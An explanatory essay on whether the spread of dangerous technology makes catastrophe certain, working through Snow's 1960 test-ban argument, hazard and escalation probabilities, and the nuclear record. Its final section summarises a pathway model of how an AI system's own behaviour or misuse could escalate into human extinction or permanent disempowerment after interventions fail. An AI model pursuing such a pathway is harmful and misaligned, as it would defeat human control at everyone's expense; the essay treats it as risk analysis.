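# Whether harms from the spread of dangerous technology imply catastrophe, and how to weigh certain lesser harms against existential risk

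## The question and its classic statement: C. P. Snow in 1960

In debates about arms races, people often argue that the spread of a dangerous technology will end civilisation. As more states or firms acquire the technology, they say, accidents, misuse or attacks are bound to follow, so disaster is certain unless someone stops the race. This spread is usually called proliferation, which covers both new holders and growth in existing holders' stocks. Nuclear weapons are the oldest case, and artificial intelligence is the most recent. People who argue this way conflate two questions. The first is whether the near-certainty of some harm gives any reason to expect the loss of everything. The second is how to choose between a certain but limited harm and a small chance of a harm from which nobody recovers.

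C. P. Snow gave the classic statement in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, an address to an American audience at the end of 1960. The Federation of American Scientists printed long excerpts in its January 1961 newsletter, *State Department in Statement to FAS Eases Restrictions on Government Scientists*, crediting the text to the New York Times of 28 December. Snow had trained as a scientist, spent twenty years as a British official and made his name as a novelist.

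Most of the address is about ethics. Snow attacked the view that scientists merely make tools and may leave others to decide how to use them. He held that scientists know certain things more directly than politicians do, and that this knowledge gives them a duty to speak. The bomb was his main example. Because he based the duty on knowledge, he needed a forecast that counted as knowledge, which helps to explain why he claimed certainty where a more cautious forecaster would have claimed a high probability.

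### The argument step by step

Near the end of the address, the argument runs as follows.

1. Plutonium is relatively easy to make, and a dozen or more states could equip themselves with fission and fusion bombs in about six years or sooner.
2. If enough states make enough bombs, some of the bombs will blow up, "through accident, or folly, or madness".
3. An agreement to restrict nuclear arms, with a halt to nuclear tests as a token beginning, carries a finite risk.
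4. Without an agreement on tests, the race between the United States and the Soviet Union speeds up and other countries join it. China and several more states hold stocks of bombs within six years, and some of those bombs go off within ten. Disaster is therefore certain.
5. "Between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate."

Snow hardly needed to spell out the conclusion, which is that the United States should accept the agreement.

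These statements differ in kind. Snow called the ease of making plutonium an "engineering truth", since physicists could work out from their own experience how many people a weapons programme needs. He thought it statistically certain that some bombs would blow up, and based this only on the number of weapons and the number of states, not on the cause of any particular explosion. His forecast for a world without a test ban draws on both claims but also depends heavily on politics. Engineering can show that a dozen states could build bombs, but not that they would. To work out how many bombs are "enough" for one to go off within ten years, Snow also needed an estimate of the chance that a weapon explodes in a given year. He offered none, so the ten-year limit is a judgement.

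Snow gave even less detail about the risk of a test ban, which he called obvious. He said the United States had been asking for "99.9 percent" security, presumably meaning near-complete assurance that inspectors would catch a hidden test. M. Stanley Livingston, the chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, was more explicit in a policy statement he drafted for the same newsletter issue. He wanted the government to move quickly towards arms agreements, even at some short-term risk to the balance of military deterrents, because he thought the risk of failing to act was greater. Snow favoured much the same policy, but he compared a risk with a certainty rather than with another risk, which makes the choice seem to need no weighing.

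### What Snow predicted, and what others made of it

Snow argued that some bombs were certain to go off, but he did not predict how many, where, or what would follow. Two accidental explosions at remote air bases would have fulfilled the forecast, and so would an exchange of thousands of warheads. He did not claim in this passage that civilisation would end. Earlier in the address, however, he said that science will decide "whether we live or die", so he had larger stakes in mind, and his listeners could easily have heard a forecast of general ruin. The word "disaster", which he used when weighing the alternatives, permits either reading. He gave no argument for equating the explosion of some bombs with a disaster, or for any view of how large the disaster would be.

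Later accounts made Snow's claim stronger. In *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022), the American political scientist Joseph Nye reports that Snow concluded in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". That phrase is not in the text of the address or in the newspaper excerpts that the Federation of American Scientists reprinted within weeks. The nearest wording is "the certainty of statistical truth". Snow may have used the stronger phrase elsewhere, but Nye gives no source. Nye also quotes Helen Caldicott, who campaigned for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s, as warning of "a mathematical certainty", and her words may later have been misattributed to Snow.

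The version in The Strategist changes the meaning of Snow's forecast. It replaces the explosion of a bomb, which could be an accident, with a war. It also leaves out the condition on which Snow based his certainty, that there would be no agreement on tests. A reader who knows that the 1960s passed without a nuclear war will take that version as plainly refuted, but Snow's actual forecast needs a more careful check.

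Goldstein and Miller, in their New Left Review article *Accidental War*, took only Snow's opening premise. They cited him for the prediction that twelve countries would be able to manufacture fissionable material by 1965. His similar point about a dozen states concerned finished bombs rather than the raw material. They used the prediction to support the view that a growing number of nuclear powers would make international conflict more dangerous, a much weaker claim than that some bombs are certain to go off.

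### Three separate claims

Much of the confusion goes away once the claims in and around Snow's argument stand apart, because each needs its own kind of evidence.

Snow's forecast for the decade after 1960 is an occurrence claim, meaning a claim that at least one harm event of a given kind will happen within a stated time. A harm event is a single damaging occurrence of any size, such as a detonation, a cyberattack or an outbreak. Evidence for such a claim comes from how many weapons exist, how many parties hold them and how often things go wrong.

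A totality claim is the claim that an existential catastrophe will happen, meaning that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its future. Snow did not make this claim, and anyone who reads "disaster" in the largest sense is adding it. The number of weapons alone cannot establish a totality claim, because a larger stock makes an explosion more likely but does not determine what the explosion would lead to.

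Snow's closing sentence about the sane man is a rule for choosing rather than a forecast. The rule is to prefer a risk to a certain harm. Someone could agree that bombs will go off and still reject the rule, for example because the alternative risks something far worse than a few explosions.

### Conditional probability and expected value

To get from an occurrence claim to a totality claim one needs a conditional probability. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability that B happens on the supposition that A does. To calculate it, divide the probability that both happen by the probability of A:

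P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

In an invented example, a thousand households cook every day for ten years. In 900 of them, at least one pan catches fire, and in 9 of those 900, the fire destroys the house. The probability of a pan fire is 90%, and the probability of losing the house, given a pan fire, is 9 divided by 900, or 1%. The probability of losing the house in this way is therefore 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. A cook who concludes that the house is almost certain to burn down because a pan fire is almost certain has ignored the 1% probability that a pan fire destroys the house.

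For nuclear weapons, the missing figure is the escalation probability, which is the probability that a detonation, once it has occurred, grows into an existential catastrophe. Proliferation may push the probability of some detonation close to one without determining the escalation probability. Snow did not estimate the escalation probability, and he did not need to in order to claim that a detonation would occur.

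Choices between harms call for a different tool, expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a traveller can buy a cheap ticket that is valid on only one train, or pay £20 more for a flexible one. If there is a 10% chance of missing the train and a new ticket would cost £90, the expected loss from the cheap ticket is 0.1 × £90, or £9, so by expected value the traveller should buy the cheap ticket. If a new ticket cost £300, the expected loss would be £30 and the flexible ticket would be the better choice. The better choice changes only because the uncertain loss is larger. Snow's rule ignores the size of the loss, which is at least a reason to re-examine the rule.

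### The ladder of outcomes

"Disaster" can refer to events of very different scale. It helps to set them out in order.

| Outcome | Meaning | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm event | A single damaging occurrence; at the lower end, one detonation | Usually possible |
| Global catastrophe | Harm on a world scale; some studies set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity | Possible |
| Collapse | The breakdown of advanced civilisation across the world | Uncertain |
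| Extinction | The end of humanity | Impossible |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future | Impossible, or nearly so |

The last entry is a wider class that includes extinction and some outcomes that leave survivors. A collapse from which people rebuild after several centuries is a global catastrophe, however many people it kills, but the same collapse is an existential catastrophe if nobody ever rebuilds. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe.

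Writers draw the boundary of this class in different places. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) reviews the main definitions, starting with the simplest, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. She finds this both too broad and too narrow. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the extinction has to be premature to count. And if our descendants evolved into another species and flourished, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would not be a disaster. Changing the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth solves both problems, but still leaves out some cases that worry people about as much. Survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic might live at subsistence level permanently. A totalitarian regime might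 use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

One way to include such cases is to count any event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The difficulty, as Greaves explains, is that nobody could then be sure at the time whether an existential catastrophe had happened. A world dictatorship may look permanent and fall after thirty years. She therefore prefers to speak of a loss of expected value. In one version an event C is an existential catastrophe if

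E[V] − E[V given C] > α (E[V] − E[V given X])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. The bracket on the right measures everything humanity stands to lose, and C must destroy more than the fraction α of it. Greaves admits that the choice of α is somewhat arbitrary, since 90% and 50% would both be reasonable.

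The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who helped establish the subject, instead define existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential. Greaves tests this definition with a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. As a rough illustration, suppose immediate extinction is worth 0, the present expectation 100, a future under the dictatorship 5, and a future after its fall 100. Once the dictatorship takes over, expected value drops from 100 to about 6 (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100). But if "potential" means the best future that remains possible, it hasn't fallen at all, because a future worth 100 is still possible. Greaves concludes that the term is useful only if it means expected value, in which case one may as well use expected value directly.

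Greaves also sees a fault in the formula above, which relies on conditional probabilities. If the dictators secretly made their rule permanent and the population found out years later, the formula would class the discovery as an existential catastrophe, because the prospects given the discovery are terrible. But the discovery would only reveal a catastrophe that had already happened. Greaves prefers to consider what an event would bring about rather than what it would reveal, an operation that philosophers call counterfactual imaging. Her final definition also requires the loss to be permanent, and it uses the probabilities that the available evidence supports.

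People disagree about these definitions because of their values as well as technicalities. Most of the definitions use premature extinction as the measure of how bad an event has to be, but Greaves notes that some ethical views deny that extinction would be enormously bad. One example is the view that relieving suffering matters far more than creating happiness. People who hold it may still want a word for permanent world dictatorship, but they would need a different measure.

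On any of these definitions, the event Snow predicted belongs at the bottom of the ladder until someone estimates the probability that it would escalate. Suppose one detonation carried a 2% chance of extinction and otherwise left humanity's prospects unchanged. The expected value of the future would fall from 100 to 98. The detonation would add to existential risk and might kill a great many people, but with α at 50%, it would itself be an existential catastrophe only if the chance of extinction were more than half.

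## Why "some will happen" can be close to certain

Snow never estimated the chance that a bomb goes off in a given year. Even a small chance can support his conclusion over a long enough period, because a risk repeated every year adds up. Working out how fast it adds up, and whether it must keep doing so, takes a short calculation and two assumptions that are easy to overlook.

### How a small annual chance accumulates

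Let p be the annual hazard, meaning the probability that a harm event occurs in a given year if none has occurred before. The probability of a quiet year is then 1 − p. If p stays the same and one year's outcome has no effect on the next, the probability of two quiet years is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the probability of n quiet years is (1 − p)^n. The only alternative to n quiet years is at least one event, so

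P(at least one event in n years) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Annual hazard | 10 years | 40 years | 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |
| 26% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At 1% a year, the probability passes one half after 69 years, roughly a lifetime. The engineer Martin Hellman, who applies industrial risk assessment to nuclear deterrence, makes the same point about a child's prospects. He argues that even a crude estimate of the hazard, accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred, is worth having. He would accept a one in 100 million chance per year that deterrence fails, which is about the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction, but he would not accept a 1% chance per year.

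The formula also gives the annual hazard that Snow's forecast required. Suppose that by certainty he meant a probability of 95%. Ten years without an explosion must then have a probability of 5%, so (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, and p is about 26%. If nearly all the danger came in the last four years, once the new states had their stocks, the annual hazard in those years would be about 53%. A hazard of 1.5% is enough to make an explosion 95% likely within two centuries, so Snow's forecast was bold mainly because of its ten-year limit.

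The same formula works across holders as well as across years. If a dozen states each ran an independent risk of about 2.5% a year, the combined risk would be 26% a year. As long as the individual risks are small, doubling the number of holders through proliferation roughly doubles the total. Goldstein and Miller went further in the New Left Review in 1962, expecting the probability of accidental war to multiply as fast as the number and destructiveness of the weapons. That would follow if each weapon carried a fixed risk. But they also thought the danger came from fallible human judgement rather than defective weapons, and a country that doubles its stock of bombs doesn't double the number of people who might misread a radar screen.

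### When the yearly odds change

The formula assumes that the hazard is constant and that the years are independent. Neither is true of nuclear weapons. There is a more general version that needs neither assumption:

P(no event in n years) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the hazard in the first year, p₂ is the hazard in the second year given that no harm occurred in the first, and so on. The formula always holds, so the argument depends on how the hazard changes over time.

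Nye objects in *The Strategist* that people who reason from coin flips ignore this movement. Human interactions, he says, are more like loaded dice, because one throw can change the odds on the next. He thinks nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, also thought one crisis could change the odds of the next, but he drew the opposite lesson from 1962. In *The Last Essay*, written in 1967, he claimed that the world survived because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev lost his nerve at the last moment, and he noted that Khrushchev later fell from power. If leaders learn from this that they lose office when they back down, the next crisis will be more dangerous.

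Changes in the yearly risk make little difference to the total risk if the average stays the same. Ten years at 1% each give a total risk of 9.6%, while nine years at zero and one at 10% give a total of 10%. Nye's objection is strong only if the average hazard falls, as it would if people stayed cautious even after they had forgotten the crisis that taught them to be.

A steady fall, on the other hand, changes everything. Nye quotes a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. Suppose the hazard is 1% this year and in each later year is 80% of what it was the year before. The hazards are 1%, 0.8%, 0.64% and so on, and their sum is

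0.01 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.05

The total probability of a nuclear war, for all time, is therefore about 5% (4.9% if one multiplies out the quiet years exactly). The same reasoning applies to a remark that Nye attributes to supporters of abolition, that even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. A hazard that starts at 1% and halves every year never reaches zero, but it adds up to only about 2% for all time. In general, an event is bound to happen eventually only if the yearly hazards add up to infinity, as they do when the hazard never drops below some fixed level above zero, however low.

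Garwin's assumption is very demanding, though. After fifty years of such progress the hazard would be about one in seven million, and it is hard to imagine an arrangement between armed states that reliable. If the hazard instead fell in the same way for ten years, to about 0.1%, and then stopped falling, the total risk over a thousand years would be about 64%. The calculation proves that disaster is not mathematically inevitable, but it does not show that 5% is a realistic figure.

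Nye also made a slip with the basic formula when he wrote that a 1% chance of nuclear war in 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. The correct figure is about 87%, because 8,000 years contain 200 periods of 40 years and 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87. Reaching 99% would take about 18,300 years. The slip doesn't affect his argument, since he doubts that anyone can project the odds over such long periods.

Uncertainty about the hazard also matters, and people often leave it out. Suppose someone thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year. For them, the chance of an event within a century is 47%, the average of 10% if the lower figure is right and 85% if the higher one is. If they knew the hazard was 1%, the average of the two figures, the chance would be 63%. Uncertainty lowers the chance because each year without an event is evidence for the lower figure. After 81 such years,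 this person should put the probability that the hazard is 0.1% at about four in five.

### The nuclear record since 1945

As of October 2026, nobody had reported a hostile or accidental nuclear detonation in the about 81 years since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. UnHerd (2021) observed that there had been no nuclear war despite some close calls.

Forecasts of how many states would have the bomb were also too high. Snow spoke of a dozen or more, but in 2022, more than sixty years later, The Strategist counted only nine. Snow's dozen were states that could build bombs, and many industrial countries probably could have by the late 1960s, but he was wrong to expect so many of them to want to. UnHerd suggests that a single bomb is of little use without a whole arsenal and the means to launch it, and that most governments have decided this isn't worth the effort. A forecast about China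 was nearly right. Goldstein and Miller's article in the New Left Review reported an expert opinion that China would probably test a bomb between late 1962 and early 1964, and China tested one in October 1964.

Snow's ten years ran out at the end of 1970 without an explosion of the kind he had in mind. However, he had assumed that there would be no agreement on tests, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground. A defender of Snow can therefore say that the world partly took his advice. But to save the forecast, the defender has to claim that this partial ban cut the hazard from something like 26% a year to a level at which a decade without such an explosion was no surprise. That is doubtful, because the treaty still let its members develop new weapons, the nuclear powers went on testing underground, and the arms race continued.

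The usual way to judge what 81 quiet years show is to find the highest annual hazard at which they would still have a 5% probability. Solving (1 − p)^81 = 0.05 gives about 3.6% a year. An average hazard much higher than that over the whole period is hard to reconcile with the record. At Snow's 26%, the probability of 81 quiet years is about three in 100 billion. At 1%, it is 44%, so the record would not be surprising. The quiet years don't show that the hazard is zero, and they don't give a lower limit for it.

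A single best estimate requires a further assumption. A rule from the mathematician Laplace starts by assuming that every possible annual hazard is equally likely. The estimate is then the number of events plus one, divided by the number of years plus two, which here gives 1/83, or 1.2% a year. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since few people would have thought a hazard of 90% as likely as one of 1%.

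More elaborate estimates are similar. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, considered nuclear war starting directly from a crisis, through an accident or misperception, or from a conventional war that turns nuclear. He concluded that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been more than 50%, which is at least 1% a year if spread evenly. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines historical evidence, expert views and forecasters' predictions, and arrives at about 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all draw on the same few decades without a nuclear war, and the experts and forecasters also know that history.

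### Near misses

Years without war can't set a lower bound on the risk, so people who want one turn to near misses. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists rules out a risk of 1% a day, since war would then be almost certain within a year. It also rules out one in a million a year, because expecting deterrence to work for about a million years is far too optimistic given the number of near misses. This lower bound depends entirely on how one interprets the near misses, whereas the upper bound follows from the absence of war alone.

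Two false alarms show the difficulty. On 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a key electronic system failed at the North American air defence command. For about four minutes, according to the press report that opens Goldstein and Miller's article in the New Left Review, it seemed that the United States might be under attack, and crews rushed planes loaded with hydrogen bombs onto runways around the world. The commander did not alert the President, because he suspected a fault in the warning system. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. One can take both cases as evidence that machines came close to starting a war, or equally as evidence that sceptical officers are a working part of the system and that more than one safeguard would have had to fail for war to begin.

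Counting near misses alone does not help us estimate the yearly chance of a detonation. Suppose there have been 50 in 81 years, none of which ended in a detonation. That is 0.62 a year, and by the same 5% test as before, the chance that any one of them ends in a detonation could be as high as 5.8%. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of 3.6% a year. If there had been 500 near misses, they would have happened ten times as often, but there would also be ten times as much evidence that they end harmlessly, so the limit would barely change, to 3.7%. Goldstein and Miller reported that some people in 1962 were alarmed by 50 known weapons failures, while others trusted the safety devices. Both groups could have cited the fact that none of the 50 had produced a nuclear detonation.

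Near misses raise the estimate only if someone can say how near they were. President Kennedy reportedly put the probability of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis at between 33% and 50%. If he was right, that crisis alone added 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points to the average annual hazard over 81 years. Nobody can check that figure, though, and Nye adds that Kennedy did not necessarily mean an unlimited war. Hellman concedes that crises differ by degrees and that it is often hard to tell which of two was more dangerous. The near misses make a hazard of one in a million very hard to believe, as the Bulletin article says, but they don't show whether it is 1% or 0.1%.

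### Would anyone be left to record a failure?

A more radical objection to relying on the record is that survival seems to be no evidence of safety, because observers in every possible history find that humanity has survived so far. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would now be alive to count the years without one. Writers on existential risk call this effect the anthropic shadow.

How much the effect matters depends on what kind of event is in question. Let q be the escalation probability, counting only escalation to human extinction. In a given year, the probability that humanity survives is then 1 − pq, and the probability that there is no detonation at all is 1 − p. Among the histories that still contain observers, the proportion with a completely quiet record after n years is

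((1 − p) / (1 − pq))^n

The quiet years keep their full value as evidence if no detonation could cause extinction (q = 0), but they have no value if every detonation would (q = 1), because the expression then equals one whatever p is. Between these extremes, the correction is smaller than one might expect. The upper limit on the annual hazard rises from 3.6% to 4.0% with q at 10%, and only to 7.0% even with q at 50%.

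An accident at an air base, or an attack on a single city, would leave billions of people alive to observe it, so the absence of any such event since 1945 is good evidence about occurrence claims. The absence of extinction is much weaker evidence about totality claims, because people can only observe that it hasn't happened. Some philosophers reject discounting the evidence in this way, arguing that survival was never guaranteed and that people who find themselves alive have learned something from it. This dispute matters a great deal for estimates of extinction risk but has little effect on Snow's forecast.

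### Russell's forecast

Russell made a much stronger prediction than Snow, twelve years earlier. His essay *The Future of Mankind* opens with the claim that one of three things would happen before the end of the twentieth century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs": the end of human life and perhaps of all life on the planet, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or the unification of the world under a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons of war. The Japan Times (2016) summarizes Russell as seeing world government as the only alternative to the other two. Writers often date the essay to 1950, when it came out in his collection *Unpopular Essays*, but *A Concise Bertrand Russell Bibliography* lists its first appearance in The New Leader, a New York magazine, on 6 March 1948.

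Russell's three outcomes are far larger events than Snow's. Two belong near the top of the ladder, at extinction and collapse, and the third is a political revolution on an unprecedented scale. But Russell also allowed more time than Snow did, so the pace he assumed was much slower. A combined hazard of about 5.5% a year would have been enough for him to be 95% sure that one of the three would happen in the nearly 53 years that remained.

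None of Russell's three outcomes happened. The anthropic shadow can't explain why the forecast failed, because two of the three, barbarism and world government, would have left survivors to observe them. Russell's list omitted the possibility that rival armed states would go on deterring each other for decades. He did make an exception for the unforeseeable, but UnHerd asks whether it was really unforeseeable in 1950 that people might muddle through. If that counts as unforeseeable, no outcome could have proved Russell wrong.

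### Do failed prophecies discredit new ones?

Some people treat the long history of forecasts like these as an argument in itself. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor reviews a century of predictions that industrial technology would destroy civilisation. After the First World War, people expected modern weapons to do it. Later generations feared nuclear blast, then worldwide fallout, then nuclear winter, as well as overpopulation, resource exhaustion, pollution and global warming. Artificial intelligence is the latest on his list. He finds the same pattern each time. Intellectuals argue, usually soundly, that something would be fatal if taken to an extreme. Then they or their popularisers move from saying it is possible in principle to saying it will happen soon. When the apocalypse hasn't arrived after about twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest,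 though no one has refuted the original argument.

Landau-Taylor's argument is best understood as a reason for suspicion. If frightening stories spread whether or not they are true, a story's popularity is poor evidence for it. He does not claim that this proves the next prediction false. He accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and he says each prediction should be assessed on its technical merits.

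His own history shows that the predictions did not all fail in the same way. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through air power. Bombers did burn London, Dresden and Tokyo in that war. It killed about seven percent of Europe's people, by Landau-Taylor's estimate, but civilisation survived. Baldwin was right that the harm would occur but wrong that it would be total, so his error does not show that warnings of war from the air were groundless.

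Warnings can also fail to come true because people act on them. Palladium counts pollution among the apocalypses that never arrived, then explains that in the 1970s most wealthy countries made industry install filters and treat its waste. *On AI Doom*, a 2026 Substack essay, makes this point in reply to the claim that people have always feared new technology and always been wrong. It credits the absence of nuclear war partly to decades of diplomacy against proliferation. It makes a similar point about the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Organisations spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, without which many systems would have broken down.

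*On AI Doom* replies mainly by questioning which past fears belong on the list. It grants that if every generation had had good reasons to expect the end of the world, it would be sensible to discount the present generation's reasons too. But it argues that nuclear weapons are the only earlier case in which experts feared for humanity's survival over a long period, and it does not present that case as reassuring. Scientists paused some genetic engineering in 1974, but not because they feared extinction. Experts never took seriously the idea that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Most experts on climate change do not expect it to cause extinction.

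This list is probably too short. The politicians and writers of the 1930s whom Landau-Taylor quotes were serious people, and they feared for civilisation even if not for the species. Laplace's rule gives the next prophecy a one in ten chance of coming true if we count the eight failures that Landau-Taylor describes, and a one in three chance if we count only the single failure in *On AI Doom*. Neither number is a reliable forecast, since the predictions concern quite different technologies. Still, even a one in ten chance would be alarming if it were accurate.

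Because of the anthropic shadow, anyone who looks back over past predictions of human extinction will find that all of them failed, however well founded they were. Past predictions of famine, or of a war that would bring down governments, are different because people would have survived to see them come true. The worldwide famines that forecasters in the late 1960s expected in the 1970s never came, and that is a reason to trust their methods less.

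## The missing step from "some" to "everything"

Suppose Snow had been right and some bombs had gone off by 1970. It would not have followed that civilisation was about to end. People who move from the first claim to the second usually reason like this:

1. Harm events of kind A will occur.
2. An event of kind A can end civilisation.
3. So civilisation will end.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, as in the earlier example of the pan fires. The weak point is the word "can", which makes premise 2 true for any escalation probability q above zero, whether one in a million or one in two. Reaching the conclusion requires a further premise about how large q is.

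The relation does hold in the other direction. A nuclear war that ends civilisation includes at least one detonation, so it can't be more probable than a detonation. Showing that no bomb will ever go off would therefore rule out nuclear extinction. But if a detonation is certain, the probability that nuclear war ends civilisation could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

The inference is persuasive partly because "kind A" tends to change its meaning between the premises. People take it to mean any detonation in premise 1, because they can call that nearly certain, and a war with thousands of warheads in premise 2. If A means any detonation in both premises, premise 2 is weak, since an accident at an air base would not end civilisation. Premise 2 is much stronger if A means all-out war in both, but then the number of weapons and holders no longer makes premise 1 nearly certain.

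### From a rate of events to a risk of totality

Let r be the average number of harm events per year, and suppose that each event escalates with the same probability q, whatever happened in the others. Events that escalate then arrive at an average rate of r × q per year. The probability that none arrives in a century is exp(−r·q·100), where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Therefore

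P(existential catastrophe within a century) = 1 − exp(−r·q·100)

This is the continuous form of the earlier accumulation formula, with r × q in place of the annual hazard. If harm events happen once a decade on average, r is 0.1, which gives the following results.

| Escalation probability q | At least one harm event in a century | Existential catastrophe in a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 1% |
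| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 10% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 63% |

The occurrence claim is practically certain in every row, while existential risk ranges from 1% to 63%. We could therefore prove the occurrence claim and still not know which row describes the world.

The formula also shows what goes wrong when "kind A" changes its meaning. Suppose detonations of any sort happen once a decade and one in a thousand leads to an existential catastrophe. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that all of this danger comes from all-out wars, which happen once in a thousand years on average and lead to an existential catastrophe one time in ten. The yearly risk is 0.001 × 0.1, again one in 10,000, because both descriptions cover the same danger. But combining the frequency from the first description with the severity from the second gives 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100. Over a century, this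 error raises the estimated risk from 1% to 63%.

Proliferation affects both r and q, and not always in the same direction. Suppose that harm events happen once a decade with q at 0.01, and that several small states then acquire a few bombs each. Their detonations double the number of harm events, but each extra event is only a tenth as likely to escalate. The risk of existential catastrophe within a century then rises only from 9.5% to 10.4%. The rise would be much larger if the small states had great-power allies who might join in.

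### The repair, and the reply to it

The conclusion that civilisation will end does follow if we add the premise that nothing improves, so that r and q both stay above some fixed positive level for ever. An existential catastrophe then becomes nearly certain in time. With one event a decade, its probability passes one half after about 70 years if q is 0.1, about 700 years if q is 0.01, and about 7,000 years if q is 0.001.

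The repaired version is a good reason not to tolerate even a small risk indefinitely. It is much weaker as a forecast about an arms race, because 7,000 years is longer than writing has existed. People who say the present race will end in ruin normally mean within a lifetime or two, and how likely that is depends on the value of q.

The added premise is also doubtful, because r and q both depend on what people learn from earlier events. After a detonation that did not escalate, governments might cut their stocks, keep warheads apart from missiles or set up better lines of communication. Suppose q is 1% for the first event and these lessons reduce it by a fifth after each event. The probability that any event ever escalates is then about 5%, by the same sum that Garwin used for a hazard that falls every year. Here the improvement comes from the harm events themselves, so some harm makes total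 loss less likely in the long run.

Learning of this kind isn't guaranteed. A detonation that achieved its aim might persuade other states that the bomb is useful. Technology can also undo the gains. If people reduce q by a fifth after each event, and new weapons raise it by a quarter before the next, q ends up where it started. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, so prevention has to come first. Any lessons that keep q low must therefore come from smaller events or from foresight.

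The dispute about the repaired inference is therefore about whether safety keeps improving faster than the danger grows. We cannot answer that with mathematics, and it is hard to believe either that safety will never improve or that it will never stop improving.

### What survived events say about q

A record of harm events that did not escalate limits q in the same way that the quiet years since 1945 limit the annual hazard. The probability that n events in a row all stop short of totality is (1 − q)^n, and setting it to 5% gives the upper limit

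q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 10 survived events this upper limit is about 26%, and after 100 it is about 3%. Statisticians often approximate the limit as 3 divided by n, a shortcut called the rule of three that works well once n exceeds about 20.

These limits fall slowly. At one event a decade, surviving ten events would take a century, and that record would still be compatible with a q of 26%. If q were that high, the existential risk over the following century would be 93%. To bring the upper limit on q down to 0.1%, and so the risk per century down to 1%, people would have to survive about 3,000 events, which would take 30,000 years at the same rate.

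Even so, the calculation favors the optimist, because it assumes that every event had the same chance of escalating, which is rarely true. The world has survived two hostile nuclear detonations, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the formula puts the limit at 78% after two events. But no other state had nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1945, so the two bombings are weak evidence about whether a detonation today would escalate. Survivor bias further weakens the evidence about extinction. A small q therefore has to rest on an understanding of how escalation would work, because the record of past events will never be long enough to establish it alone.

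### Evidence for each step

One way to build up that understanding is to split the path from the first harm to the final loss into steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, do this for artificial intelligence with what they call a pathway-and-barrier approach, which would work for nuclear weapons with little change. For a sudden catastrophe, their path runs roughly as follows:

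1. A hazardous process begins, through an AI system's own behaviour, human misuse, an organisation's mistake or pressure from competitors.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. People try to intervene and fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
6. The survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what a viable future needs.
7. An existential outcome follows.

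At each transition, the analyst asks what would move the process forward and what might stop it. The central rule is that every transition needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki say that some pathways skip steps or go through several at once, so the list is an illustration rather than a fixed sequence.

They apply this rule to infrastructure. Electricity keeps communications running, communications support logistics, and logistics deliver food and medicine. Models of interdependent networks show that failures can cascade between them, which makes the coupled system more fragile than any network alone. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this as a reason to study the third step, but they add that an analyst would need to know how real networks depend on each other and what backup they have. The models provide no evidence about the sixth step, whether people could rebuild afterwards.

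Arguments from proliferation omit that sixth step more often than any other. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that destroys the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone. The claim that civilisation could never recover also needs its own support, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover later.

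Sienicki and Sienicki also set out how the probabilities fit together. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let E be any of three endpoints, namely human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

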